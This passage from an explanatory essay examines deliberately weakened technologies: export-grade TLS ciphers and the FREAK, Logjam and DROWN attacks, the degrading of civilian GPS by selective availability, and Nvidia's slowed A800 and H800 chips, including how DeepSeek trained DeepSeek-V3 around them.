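The attack was practical because many websites used the same primes, each of which needed its own computation. Generating suitable primes takes work, and reusing them seemed harmless. One 512-bit prime, built into many versions of Apache, accounted for 82% of the vulnerable sites, and another accounted for 10%. The researchers prepared tables for both. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4% of HTTPS sites accepted export Diffie-Hellman, so two computations of a week each exposed more than 7% of all HTTPS sites in that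 group.

Some browsers give up on a handshake in less than seventy seconds. But the researchers found they could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it minor warnings, each of which restarted its timer. Some servers also reused their secret exponent, for two hours in Microsoft's case, so an attacker could work it out from one connection and use it on the next.

### DROWN: 40-bit keys in an abandoned protocol

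SSLv2, the second version of SSL, was in normal use for only about a year before SSLv3 replaced it in 1996. Modern browsers did not support it, so server operators had little reason to worry about leaving it switched on until Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) used it in *DROWN* to decrypt connections made with the current version of TLS.

DROWN is not a downgrade attack in its general form, because the victim's browser connects with modern TLS throughout. The attacker records about 1,000 of these connections, each of which contains a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key, and then tries to decrypt one of them by questioning a server that uses the same key for SSLv2:

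1. The attacker alters a recorded secret slightly, without being able to read it, and sends it to the server in an SSLv2 handshake that uses a 40-bit export cipher.
2. The server decrypts what it has received. If the result has the proper format, the server uses the five secret bytes in it as the key. If not, it makes up five random bytes and continues as though nothing were wrong.
3. The server immediately sends back a message encrypted with that key. The attacker tries all 2^40 possible keys until one fits.
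4. The attacker sends the same altered secret again. If the same key fits the new reply, the format was right. If it does not, the server has made up new random bytes, so the format was wrong.

Every altered secret with the right format reveals a little about the original. After about 40,000 connections to the server, the attacker can reconstruct one of the recorded secrets and read the connection it came from. Programmers had added the random bytes in step 2 after Daniel Bleichenbacher published a similar attack in 1998, to stop attackers from learning whether the format was right. But with a 40-bit key, the attacker can find the bytes and see whether they change.

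The whole attack requires testing about 2^50 keys, or more than a quadrillion. In slides for their USENIX talk, the researchers estimated that a simple program would have needed 114 days and $21,000 worth of ordinary processors. They rewrote the program for graphics cards. Each card could test 515 million keys a second, about 600 times the combined speed of the machines Damien Doligez used to break Netscape's 40-bit encryption in 1995. On rented Amazon computers, the attack then took under eight hours and cost $440.

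About 17% of HTTPS servers still supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable. The other vulnerable servers shared their RSA keys with another machine that supported SSLv2, often an email server. An operator could therefore remove SSLv2 from a website and still leave the site exposed.

Errors in OpenSSL made the problem worse. Its developers meant to disable SSLv2 by default in 2010, but they only removed its ciphers from the list that servers offered. A client could still request an export cipher that was not on the list and get it. Another error, present from at least 1998 until March 2015, allowed a much faster version of DROWN that took under a minute on one PC, which was fast enough to interfere with a live connection. 26% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to this version.

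### How far export policy was to blame

Princeton CITP concluded that the NSA's policy of weakening exports had "boomeranged on the agency". Adrian, who worked on all three investigations, argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules in time for SSLv3, which Netscape drafted while Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the rules was under way.

A reader commenting on *Attack of the week* disagreed, arguing that FREAK came mostly from a programming error in browsers, combined with servers reusing temporary keys. Servers had kept weak modes because some old browsers could use nothing better.

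The tests that uncovered FREAK give this objection some support, because they also revealed serious errors unrelated to export keys. Java's TLS software, for example, would skip most of the handshake and accept an impostor as any website the attacker chose, with no encryption. Programmers would clearly have made mistakes in TLS without export rules, but the mistake behind FREAK would then have been harmless. The browser accepted a key that the real server had signed, and the key's only flaw was that it was too short.

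Logjam is harder to blame on programmers, because browsers and servers could follow the standard correctly and still be vulnerable. The protocol's designers had left the name of the cipher suite out of the signature. That was their error, not the government's, but it became dangerous because one of the suites was deliberately weak. Adrian and colleagues counted 45,100 popular sites that an attacker could force to use a 512-bit prime. Without an attack, only 118 would have used one with an ordinary browser.

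In their Logjam research, Adrian and colleagues also found a weakness that export rules do not explain. Many servers shared 1,024-bit primes, which people had chosen because they seemed strong enough. The team estimated that about $13 million worth of custom hardware could compute the table needed to attack one of these primes in a year, and that a table for the most common prime would let an attacker read traffic on about two-thirds of the virtual private networks they sampled. Leaked documents about the NSA's ability to read such traffic are consistent with the agency having done this, but do not prove it.

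Export rules were only partly responsible for DROWN. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of its discoverers worked, blamed the regulations for SSLv2's weakness. But SSLv2 had other faults that no regulation required, including a handshake with no check against tampering, and the underlying method of attack had nothing to do with exports. Still, the general attack was affordable only because the attacker had to search just 40 bits at a time. The OpenSSL error behind the faster version also involved a handshake field that existed for export ciphers, in which the browser sent most of the key unencrypted.

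So the export rules were necessary for FREAK, Logjam and the general form of DROWN, but not sufficient. From 2000 onward, the people who wrote and ran the software could have removed the weak modes, and they can fairly be criticized because they mostly did not. The government could also have expected its rules to have this effect, because removing an old mode risked cutting off some customers, while the danger of keeping it was invisible until somebody found an attack.

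The actual harm is unknown. The percentages measure how many servers an attacker could have exploited, and the DROWN team had no reason to believe anyone had used its attack before the announcement.

### Removing the weak modes

OpenSSL had released a fix for FREAK in January 2015, two months before the public announcement, and Apple and Microsoft followed in March. Adrian reports that the share of trusted HTTPS servers accepting export RSA fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in the week after 3 March, and to 1.8% a year later. Most of the affected sites appear to have belonged to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that run servers for many organisations, so a few companies could fix many sites at once.

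Browser makers could not fix Logjam by correcting an error, because a browser had no way to tell an export handshake from an ordinary one. Instead, they made their browsers reject 512-bit primes and planned to phase out 768-bit and 1,024-bit ones. Google went further and removed this form of Diffie-Hellman from Chrome, leaving a newer version based on elliptic curves. Websites that still used short primes stopped working in these browsers, so their operators had a strong reason to upgrade.

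Browser makers could not protect users from DROWN because the weakness was entirely on the servers. On the day of the announcement, 1 March 2016, OpenSSL (2016) released a version that made it impossible to set up a vulnerable TLS server. Operators still had to install it on every machine that shared a key. By 26 March, the share of vulnerable HTTPS servers had fallen only from 33% to 28%. It did not drop to about 1.2% until 2019.

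TLS 1.3, which was still a draft when DROWN appeared, dropped RSA key exchange and limited Diffie-Hellman to a few strong groups. The final standard, published in 2018, kept both changes and has no export suites. But a server that also runs older versions can remain at risk. Aviram and colleagues cite earlier research showing that if a server uses the same certificate for TLS 1.3 and an older version, an attacker can exploit RSA key exchange in the older version to attack TLS 1.3 connections.

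## The degraded civilian GPS signal, 1990 to 2000

When the US military stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal on 2 May 2000, nobody had to update a receiver. No weak mode remained, whereas export ciphers had remained in web software. While the signal was degraded, the error also affected American soldiers who carried civilian receivers.

### How a receiver finds its position

The Global Positioning System has at least 24 satellites, about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth. Each one broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. A receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that takes 0.07 seconds to arrive has travelled 21,000 kilometres.

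A receiver's distance from one satellite places it somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix its position if its clock were perfect. Because its cheap clock is imperfect, the receiver uses a fourth satellite and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error.

The satellites' clocks have to be extremely accurate because the receiver multiplies any error in them by the speed of light. A clock error of one billionth of a second makes the distance wrong by 30 centimetres, and an error of a third of a millionth of a second makes it wrong by 100 metres.

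GPS satellites broadcast an open signal for civilians and an encrypted one for the military. In a history of GPS policy, Weeden (2025) found that the Pentagon had told the designers in a memo as early as 1973 to consider civilian needs, although many histories credit President Reagan with opening GPS to civilians after a Soviet fighter shot down an off-course Korean airliner in 1983. According to Spirent's *Selective Availability*, a company blog post, the designers thought civilian receivers would never be accurate to better than 100 metres, but by the end of the 1980s receivers were accurate to about 20 metres.

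### How the military added the error

The military responded with selective availability, which it switched on in March 1990. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, which the government prepared for the announcement in 2000, describes two methods. The satellites shifted their clock signals back and forth, which engineers call dithering, and they broadcast slightly false data about their orbits. If a satellite's clock was 100 billionths of a second ahead, a receiver would place the satellite 30 metres too close. False orbit data had a similar effect because the receiver measured from the wrong point.

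The deliberate clock errors had to differ from satellite to satellite, because a receiver would have treated a shift common to all the satellites as an error in its own clock and still calculated the right position. The errors also varied over time in a way that prevented users from quickly averaging them out. This variation followed a code, and military receivers with the right key could remove it.

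With the deliberate error switched on, a civilian receiver's horizontal position was accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time. Without the error, the figure would have been 10 to 30 metres, according to the National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study that Congress ordered. The specification for the encrypted military signal was 21 metres. The president and the defence secretary could also raise the civilian error well above 100 metres, but by the mid-1990s that would have endangered ships, aircraft and other civilian users that relied on the signal.

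### Which attackers it could hinder

The Pentagon wanted to prevent an enemy from getting positions accurate to 30 metres or better directly from the civilian signal. It worried most about guided weapons. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, calculated how much the degradation would affect different missiles.

Degrading the civilian signal made almost no difference to the ballistic missiles that poorer countries owned. GPS could make a Scud 20% to 25% more accurate, which was too little to matter, and the degraded signal could provide most of that gain.

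Cruise missiles were a greater concern. A missile with conventional explosives had a low chance of destroying a wooden building with the degraded signal and a high chance with the undegraded one. Even the undegraded signal was not accurate enough for attacking a sturdy industrial installation. The degraded signal was accurate enough for attacking ports, warehouses and airfields, because they were so large, and for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which could be effective even if they landed hundreds of metres from the target.

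These estimates assumed that the attacker knew the target's location to within about five metres. If the attacker's map was off by 50 metres, a better signal would not help much against a single building. The degradation could therefore stop an attacker only if the target was small, stationary and accurately mapped, and the attacker had no other way to correct the signal. Pace and colleagues concluded that the basic signal, even with the error, was more useful to such countries than the extra accuracy.

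### Differential GPS

Civilians could correct the signal with differential GPS. Two receivers near each other have almost the same error from a given satellite, so a receiver at a known location can measure the error and send it to the other.

Suppose a station on the coast is at a point that surveyors have measured precisely, and a fishing boat is a few kilometres offshore:

1. The station calculates from its known position that a certain satellite is 21,000,000 metres away.
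2. It then measures the distance from the signal's travel time, allowing for its own clock, and gets 21,000,045 metres. The signal is therefore making the satellite seem 45 metres too far away.
3. The station broadcasts this by radio as a correction of minus 45 metres for that satellite, and does the same for every other satellite in view.
4. The boat measures its own distance from the satellite as 21,003,347 metres, subtracts 45 and gets 21,003,302.
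5. After correcting the other distances in the same way, the boat calculates its position.

If the boat's true distance was 21,003,300 metres, the correction reduced the error from 47 metres to 2. The remaining 2 metres come from errors that the station and the boat do not share, such as noise in the boat's receiver.

A differential GPS station needs neither the military's code nor any information about whether the signal has been deliberately degraded. It measures the total error, which also includes atmospheric delays and unintentional errors in the satellite's clock and orbit data. Differential GPS was therefore more accurate than both the undegraded civilian signal and the military signal.

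The dithering did make the work harder, because corrections soon went out of date. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the fuller report on the technical half of the joint study, calculated how long a correction would last without dithering. An undithered satellite clock gains or loses about 5 parts in 10 trillion. Multiplied by the speed of light, that produces a distance error that grows by 0.15 millimetres per second and reaches 20 centimetres after 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes. With the dithering on, stations had to send corrections far more often, which used up radio capacity.

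The US Coast Guard set up a network of such stations to broadcast corrections to ships from radio beacons. It gave positions accurate to 1 to 3 metres, according to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). The Federal Aviation Administration planned an even larger system for aircraft, with 24 reference stations across the country and corrections sent by satellite. Both agencies belonged to the Department of Transportation, which was therefore paying to remove an error that the Pentagon was paying to add. Weeden recounts that the Pentagon regarded the aviation system as a threat to national security, while the Department of Transportation thought it necessary for safe and efficient flying.

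Surveyors and scientists went further with carrier-phase methods. An ordinary receiver times a pattern of code in the signal. A carrier-phase receiver also tracks the radio wave that carries the code, whose wavelength is 19 centimetres on the main civilian frequency of 1,575.42 megahertz. The receiver can measure its place within one wave to a few millimetres, but surveyors also had to work out how many whole waves lay between it and the satellite, which they did by comparing two receivers that tracked the same satellites over time. Subtracting one receiver's measurements from the other's cancelled the satellite's clock error, including any that the military had added. The results could be accurate to within centimetres, enough to measure movements of the Earth's crust.

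### American troops with civilian receivers

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, less than five months after the U.S. military had switched on selective availability. American troops had to cross a desert with few roads or landmarks, and GPS was clearly useful even though only 16 satellites were in orbit and they provided three-dimensional positions for just 18 hours a day. But the army had few military receivers, with only 500 demonstration sets when the deployment began, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*. Scientific American reports that the military's portable set weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000.

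The Pentagon therefore bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers, mostly small sets that soldiers called "sluggers", as the National Research Council reported. Some units and individuals ordered their own, and some soldiers received sets in the mail from their parents. Even so, when the ground war began in February 1991, only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in one army corps had GPS.

None of the civilian sets could remove the deliberate error, so in September 1990 the government set it to zero for the troops it was sending into action. The error was meant as a protection in wartime, and removing it also improved the signal for anyone in Iraq with a civilian receiver. The government restored the error on 1 July 1991, after the war. It set the error to zero again for the military operation in Haiti in 1994 and 1995, for the same reason.

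The degradation may still have been worthwhile despite these decisions. Commanders may have judged that Iraq and Haiti had no weapons that could exploit the better signal, and they might have chosen differently against a more capable enemy. The shortage of military receivers was also temporary, but soldiers would keep carrying civilian sets as long as they remained cheaper and lighter.

### The studies of 1995 and the directive of 1996

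In May 1995 the two academies recommended that the government set the error to zero immediately and give up the capability after three years. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who chaired the policy half of the study, and Laurence Adams, who chaired the technical half, wrote that the Pentagon had been using selective availability "as a crutch". Because commanders believed they could always turn up the error in a war, they had been slow to develop better ways of denying GPS to an enemy.

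Pentagon officials made two arguments for keeping the civilian signal degraded. They said an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal than differential GPS, because the plain signal took less effort and skill to use. They also said that if an enemy did set up a differential station, American forces could jam it or find and destroy it.

The technical committee answered that anyone who could build a GPS-guided weapon could also run a differential station or use a commercial one, though it accepted that enemies might not yet be doing so. Pace and colleagues partly supported both sides. They thought the radio beacons that broadcast corrections would be fairly easy to jam, but that a large network of them would be difficult to hunt down. The transmitters were small, needed as little as one watt of power and could stand next to a hospital or in a neutral country. At night their signals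 bounced off the upper atmosphere and travelled much further than by day.

The committee's alternative was to jam the civilian signal in the war zone while American forces used the encrypted one on a second frequency. At the time, most military receivers found the encrypted signal by first locking on to the civilian one, so an American jammer could have left American troops without either. The National Research Council believed that the technology for receivers without this problem already existed, and that the military could train its forces to work under jamming in less than three years.

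Congress also wanted another way to deny GPS to hostile forces. Under its *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, the Pentagon would have to stop using selective availability after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan that included such methods. In March 1996, after nearly a year of argument between departments, President Clinton issued a directive on GPS. The White House said it intended to end the degradation "within a decade", while giving the military enough time and money to prepare. From 2000, the president was to receive an annual report on whether to continue the degradation.

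### The switch-off

The first of these reports was enough to end selective availability. The Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has published the White House file on the decision, in which Defense Secretary William Cohen concluded that selective availability provided "minimal military utility". On 28 April 2000, two of the president's advisers, Samuel Berger and Neal Lane, summarised Cohen's case to Clinton, writing that the risk of adversaries exploiting GPS was low, that the military could block the signal in one region if a threat appeared, and that accuracy for civilian users would improve up to tenfold.

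Clinton signed the order the same day. It told the Pentagon to set the error to zero on all satellites on 2 May, but to do nothing that would prevent the error from being restored. In his public *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* on 1 May, Clinton (2000) said the change would come at midnight that night.

*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a page of measurements from the National Geodetic Survey and the Air Force, shows the error disappearing within a minute or two at about 04:05 Universal Time. It disappeared at the same time at reference stations as far apart as Alaska, Kenya, Antarctica and Wuhan, China. At a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95% of the positions recorded on 1 May fell within 45 metres of the centre. On 3 May, 95% fell within 6.3 metres.

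Both Kentucky figures are better than most users would have seen, because the station had an expensive receiver that compared two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. In a moving-vehicle test in south-east England that Lopez reported in Flight International, every position was within 32 metres of the true location and the average error was 13.8 metres. Errors of that size often determined whether a driver could tell which of two parallel roads the car was on.

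The equipment for adding the error remained on the satellites. Removing it would have been expensive, and it shared a module with the encryption that protected the military signal. The government left the error at zero after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the Air Force still planned to include the feature in its next generation of satellites, GPS III. A government advisory board objected that the plan caused international mistrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. On 18 September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the GPS III satellites without the feature. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* says this made the decision of 2000 permanent.

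### Which reasons mattered

The workarounds had made selective availability much less useful, but they do not explain why it ended in 2000. The academies had described them in detail five years earlier, but the Pentagon had kept the error on. An early draft of the advisers' memo to Clinton mentioned the many ways of getting very precise positions despite the error. Somebody crossed that passage out, and the final version does not mention the workarounds.

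Civilian demand had meanwhile grown. The academies put the world market for GPS goods and services at about $2 billion in 1995. By 2000 the government's estimate was $8 billion, with more than four million users. This growth raised the economic cost of keeping the error and made increasing it in a crisis less realistic.

The new ability to jam GPS in one region probably did the most to change the Pentagon's position, since the 1996 directive had given the military time to prepare for such jamming. Lopez reported that the Pentagon could still apply selective availability to a single region, but the government's FAQ contradicts him. The degradation had always been global, and regional denial meant jamming. The threat had also not grown, and White House staff wrote in the file that enemy systems using GPS for targeting "have not materialized as expected".

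Foreign competition seems to have affected the timing. In 1995 the academies had pointed to GLONASS, the Russian navigation system, which broadcast an open signal about as accurate as undegraded GPS. But Russia had since let many of its satellites fail without replacing them, and the advisers did not mention GLONASS to Clinton. They told him instead that a decision now might influence the European Union, which was considering its own navigation system, Galileo. "We hope to discourage Galileo's development," they wrote. The White House's public fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), covered the benefits to drivers, hikers and lobster fishermen and the new ability to degrade the signal regionally, but did not mention Galileo.

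### Did it deny an enemy anything?

No public evidence shows that selective availability ever foiled an attack. The government turned it off for the Gulf War and for the military operation in Haiti. In 1995, Pace and colleagues judged the threat from hostile use of GPS to be minor, and the White House staff came to a similar view in 2000.

A defender of the policy could answer that the threat stayed small partly because the signal was poor. The academies conceded that the error, together with uncertainty about American policy, might have temporarily deterred foreign armed forces. A government deciding whether to build a GPS-guided missile could not be sure how accurate the signal would be on the day it fired. This argument is hard to test, and the Clinton library's copy of Cohen's memo is almost entirely blacked out, so the intelligence behind his judgement remains secret.

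But the deterrent would have worked only on countries that could build such a missile and could not arrange a differential correction, which was a much easier task. Pace and colleagues thought that where differential networks existed, weapons that used them could appear within 12 to 18 months. More plausibly, the error slowed down less organised users, such as a militia with a few shop-bought receivers. With an error of 100 metres, they could still have found their way across a desert but could not have aimed precisely at a building.

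The harm to civilians is easier to see. A car's navigation system could be wrong by a block or two. Oil companies, foresters and relief agencies had to buy differential equipment for jobs that a plain receiver could do after May 2000. Some spending on differential equipment would have happened anyway, because airliners and ships in harbour needed better accuracy than even the undegraded signal provided, as well as a warning when a satellite malfunctioned.

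### Jamming as the replacement

Regional jamming is much more precisely targeted than a worldwide error because it spares users outside the region. It is harsher inside the region, however, because a jammer can leave civilians with no position at all, whereas selective availability still gave them one accurate to 100 metres.

Weeden argues that the policy also had a lasting side effect. Because the Pentagon wanted to be able to jam civilian signals, it had less reason to make them resistant to jamming. American officials in the 1990s tended to assume that only the United States would be able to jam signals well. Many others have since learned to do it, and to broadcast false signals that give receivers a wrong position. By 2024, such interference was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. Selective availability did not cause this,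 and GPS signals are so faint at the ground that somebody would have learned to jam them anyway. But stronger protection for civilian signals might have limited the damage.

### Galileo and BeiDou

The academies had warned that the degradation encouraged other countries to build their own systems, and hoped that ending it might prevent this. Foreign governments were reluctant to depend on a signal that the Pentagon reserved the right to degrade. If the error had been their main complaint, ending it should have weakened the case for Galileo.

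Europeans had been interested in satellite navigation since the 1980s, and the United States had blocked both an international system and European participation in GPS. The European Union started the Galileo programme in 1999 because it wanted independence and a stronger space industry, neither of which a better American signal could provide. According to Weeden, American attempts to talk the Europeans out of Galileo only strengthened their support. Some American officials hoped that an accurate, free signal would leave the whole world relying on a system that the US military controlled, but the Europeans were worried about that reliance.

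Galileo then threatened the replacement for selective availability. The Europeans planned to put their protected government signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so the United States could not jam the European signal without also jamming its own. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to several European defence ministers to ask for a change, but the ministers had no say over the programme. The two sides settled the matter only in 2004, when the Europeans agreed to move their signal and both sides promised that their civilian signals would work together.

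The case that selective availability led to BeiDou, China's system, is weaker still. China approved the first version in 1994, while the error was on, so the error may have been one reason for it. But China launched the first satellites in late 2000, several months after the United States turned the error off, and continued to expand the system for two decades. A country that thought it might one day fight the United States had good reason not to guide its weapons by an American signal, however accurate in peacetime. GLONASS could not have been a response, since the Soviet Union began launching its satellites in 1982.

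The degradation therefore probably strengthened the argument for foreign systems without being decisive for any of them. Those systems would now make it less effective. Many phones use GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou at the same time, so they could rely on the other three if the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal again.

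## The A800 and H800 chips, with slower links between chips

In late 2022 and 2023, Nvidia sold Chinese companies AI chips that calculated about as fast as its best ones but exchanged data with one another more slowly. Nvidia built the slower links into the chips, so buyers had to accept them or find ways to depend on them less.

### Why chips have to exchange data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, comparing its prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusting its weights, over trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, far too many for the memory of one chip. Its training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, so a single chip would have needed 318 years even if it could have held the model.

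Companies therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, usually in several ways at once. Groups of chips can each work on different texts, but they have to combine their adjustments so that every copy of the model stays the same. Different chips can also hold different layers of the model, which process each token in turn, so the chips have to pass their results along. Chips can also share the calculations within a single layer. This method, called tensor parallelism, depends most on fast links because the chips have to exchange partial results at every layer.

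Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips pass data to one another, matters because a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Suppose a chip calculates for three seconds and then exchanges results for one second. If its link runs at half the speed, the exchange takes two seconds and the cycle takes five seconds instead of four. But if the chip can exchange one set of results while it calculates the next, the cycle takes three seconds with either link.

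Chips in a large cluster communicate over two kinds of connection. NVLink, Nvidia's own link, joins the chips within a server (eight in DeepSeek's case), and a slower network joins the servers. Nvidia slowed NVLink in the A800 and H800.

### The two conditions of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released a rule that required a licence for sending the most capable AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The rule applied to a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

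- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.
- Its computing speed, in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches the computing limit, because 300 × 16 = 4,800. So does one that performs 600 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers.

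The government had conflicting aims. Kendler (2022), a senior official at the bureau, told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the United States now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. But she said the bureau had drawn the rule narrowly to protect ordinary trade. According to Asia Financial, American officials also wanted to avoid a shock that would make Chinese companies abandon American chips and work harder on developing their own.

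The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering either figure, and it chose the link speed. The A800 differed from the A100 only in its link speed, which fell from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Nvidia may have gone well below the limit of 600 because that limit applied to all of a chip's connections combined.

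In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its newer H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers on their hardware, reported that Nvidia had cut the link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Nvidia had also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers. Some scientific simulations need that precision, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

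The H800's computing speed for AI remained far above the limit. During training, DeepSeek's chips averaged 432 trillion operations a second, which Zhao and colleagues give as 43.73% of the maximum for 16-bit numbers. The maximum was therefore about 988 trillion. Multiplying that by 16, the number of bits, gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the rule's limit of 4,800.

The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the limits. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). If so, buyers could not restore the missing speed with a small program, the way Fortify's users had restored strong encryption in Netscape's browser.

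About $400 million of Nvidia's Chinese sales were at stake in a single quarter, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, so the company had good reason to move fast. The A800 was in production by the end of October 2022, and by early November two large Chinese server makers, Inspur and H3C, had products that used it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800 when Nvidia announced it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

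### How DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers, according to the technical report it published with the model (DeepSeek, 2024).

DeepSeek-V3's design made communication between chips unusually important. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each of these layers picks eight of 256 experts for a token and adds one that every token uses. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are therefore used for any one token, which saves a great deal of calculation. But DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so at every such layer the chips had to send each token's data to the chosen experts and collect the results.

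DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the calculation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the slower links mainly by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. Training on a batch of text involves a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another and cuts both into short stages. While one batch's data is travelling between chips, the chips calculate on the other batch. Almost all of the communication between experts therefore happened during calculation instead of holding it up.

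DualPipe feeds batches into the row of chips from both ends and needs extra memory for a second copy of the weights. Feeding from both ends later proved unnecessary, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Chips that hold later layers also had to wait for those that hold earlier ones, which took up about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step.

Moving the data also took up part of each chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations. DeepSeek assigned 20 of them to communication, including sending data to the network, forwarding it to the right chip and adding up the results that came back. Its engineers also wrote low-level instructions to keep this traffic from interfering with the other 112. DeepSeek considered communication a poor use of these expensive units and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for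 it.

Finally, the engineers limited how far the data had to travel. The network between servers carried about 50 gigabytes a second in each direction for every chip. NVLink managed about 160, even on the H800. The engineers therefore sent as little as possible over the network and let NVLink do the rest:

1. The model chooses eight experts for a token, all of them in at most four of the eight servers.
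2. The chip that holds the token's data sends it over the network once to each of those servers.
3. Within each server, the receiving chip passes the data over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts.
4. The results come back by the same route, and the chips add them together along the way.

With the limit, the data made at most four trips across the network, instead of the eight it would have needed if each of the eight experts had been in a different server.

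These figures also show that the slowed NVLink had capacity to spare. NVLink could pass a token's data to an average of 3.2 experts on a server (160 / 50) in the time the network took to deliver it there. Across four servers, the data could reach about 13 experts, but the model used only eight. The network was the bottleneck for this part of the work, so the H100's faster NVLink would probably have helped DeepSeek little.

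Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek didn't use tensor parallelism during training because the slower NVLink would have made it too inefficient. Tensor parallelism also spreads a model's memory needs over more chips, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. The chips recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and they did most calculations with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit format also halved the data sent to the experts. When DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

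### What the $5.576 million covers

The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours equals about 57 days of running all 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It said this covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes engineers' salaries because it counts only chip time. With these costs included, a company starting from nothing would have had to spend more to produce the model.

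### Did the slower links matter?

The weakening seems to have failed. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time. Tencent estimated in April 2023 that the H800 would cut the training time for its largest AI system from 11 days to four. A month later, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the controls were having "only minimal effects" on China's technology sector. By October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had itself concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

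This is good evidence that slower links could not stop a capable company from training a leading model, though they may still have had an effect. Tencent compared the H800 with the systems it already had, so we can't tell from its estimate how much faster an H100 would have been.

Industry experts thought the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest American chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. DeepSeek's report allows a rough check of the slowdown. DeepSeek assigned 20 of each chip's 132 units, or 15%, to communication. If calculation alone determined the speed, and an H100 could have used all 132 units for it, the same training would have taken about 18% longer on the H800 (132/112). But an H100 would also have needed some units to handle traffic between servers, so this part of the slowdown was probably smaller. A direct test would require training the same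 model on 2,048 H100s.

Working around the slower links also took engineers' time, which chip-hours do not include. DeepSeek had people who could rewrite the way a chip handles its traffic, and a less skilled team would have lost more speed. One analyst had called the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. However, DeepSeek later released its communication software, DeepEP, for anyone to use, so other teams did not have to do all the work again, as with the encryption code in Schneier's textbook.

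Some of DeepSeek's methods were clearly responses to the weaker chip. Zhao and colleagues say the model's design took the H800's limits into account, for example by avoiding tensor parallelism. But most of DeepSeek's savings came from methods that would have been worthwhile without the export rule. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion operations to train on each token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its weights for every token. This difference comes mainly from DeepSeek's mixture of experts, which would have saved as much calculation on an H100. A mixture of experts also requires more communication between chips, so a company designing only around slow links would have had reason to avoid it. Calculating with 8-bit numbers would have been worthwhile on unrestricted chips too.

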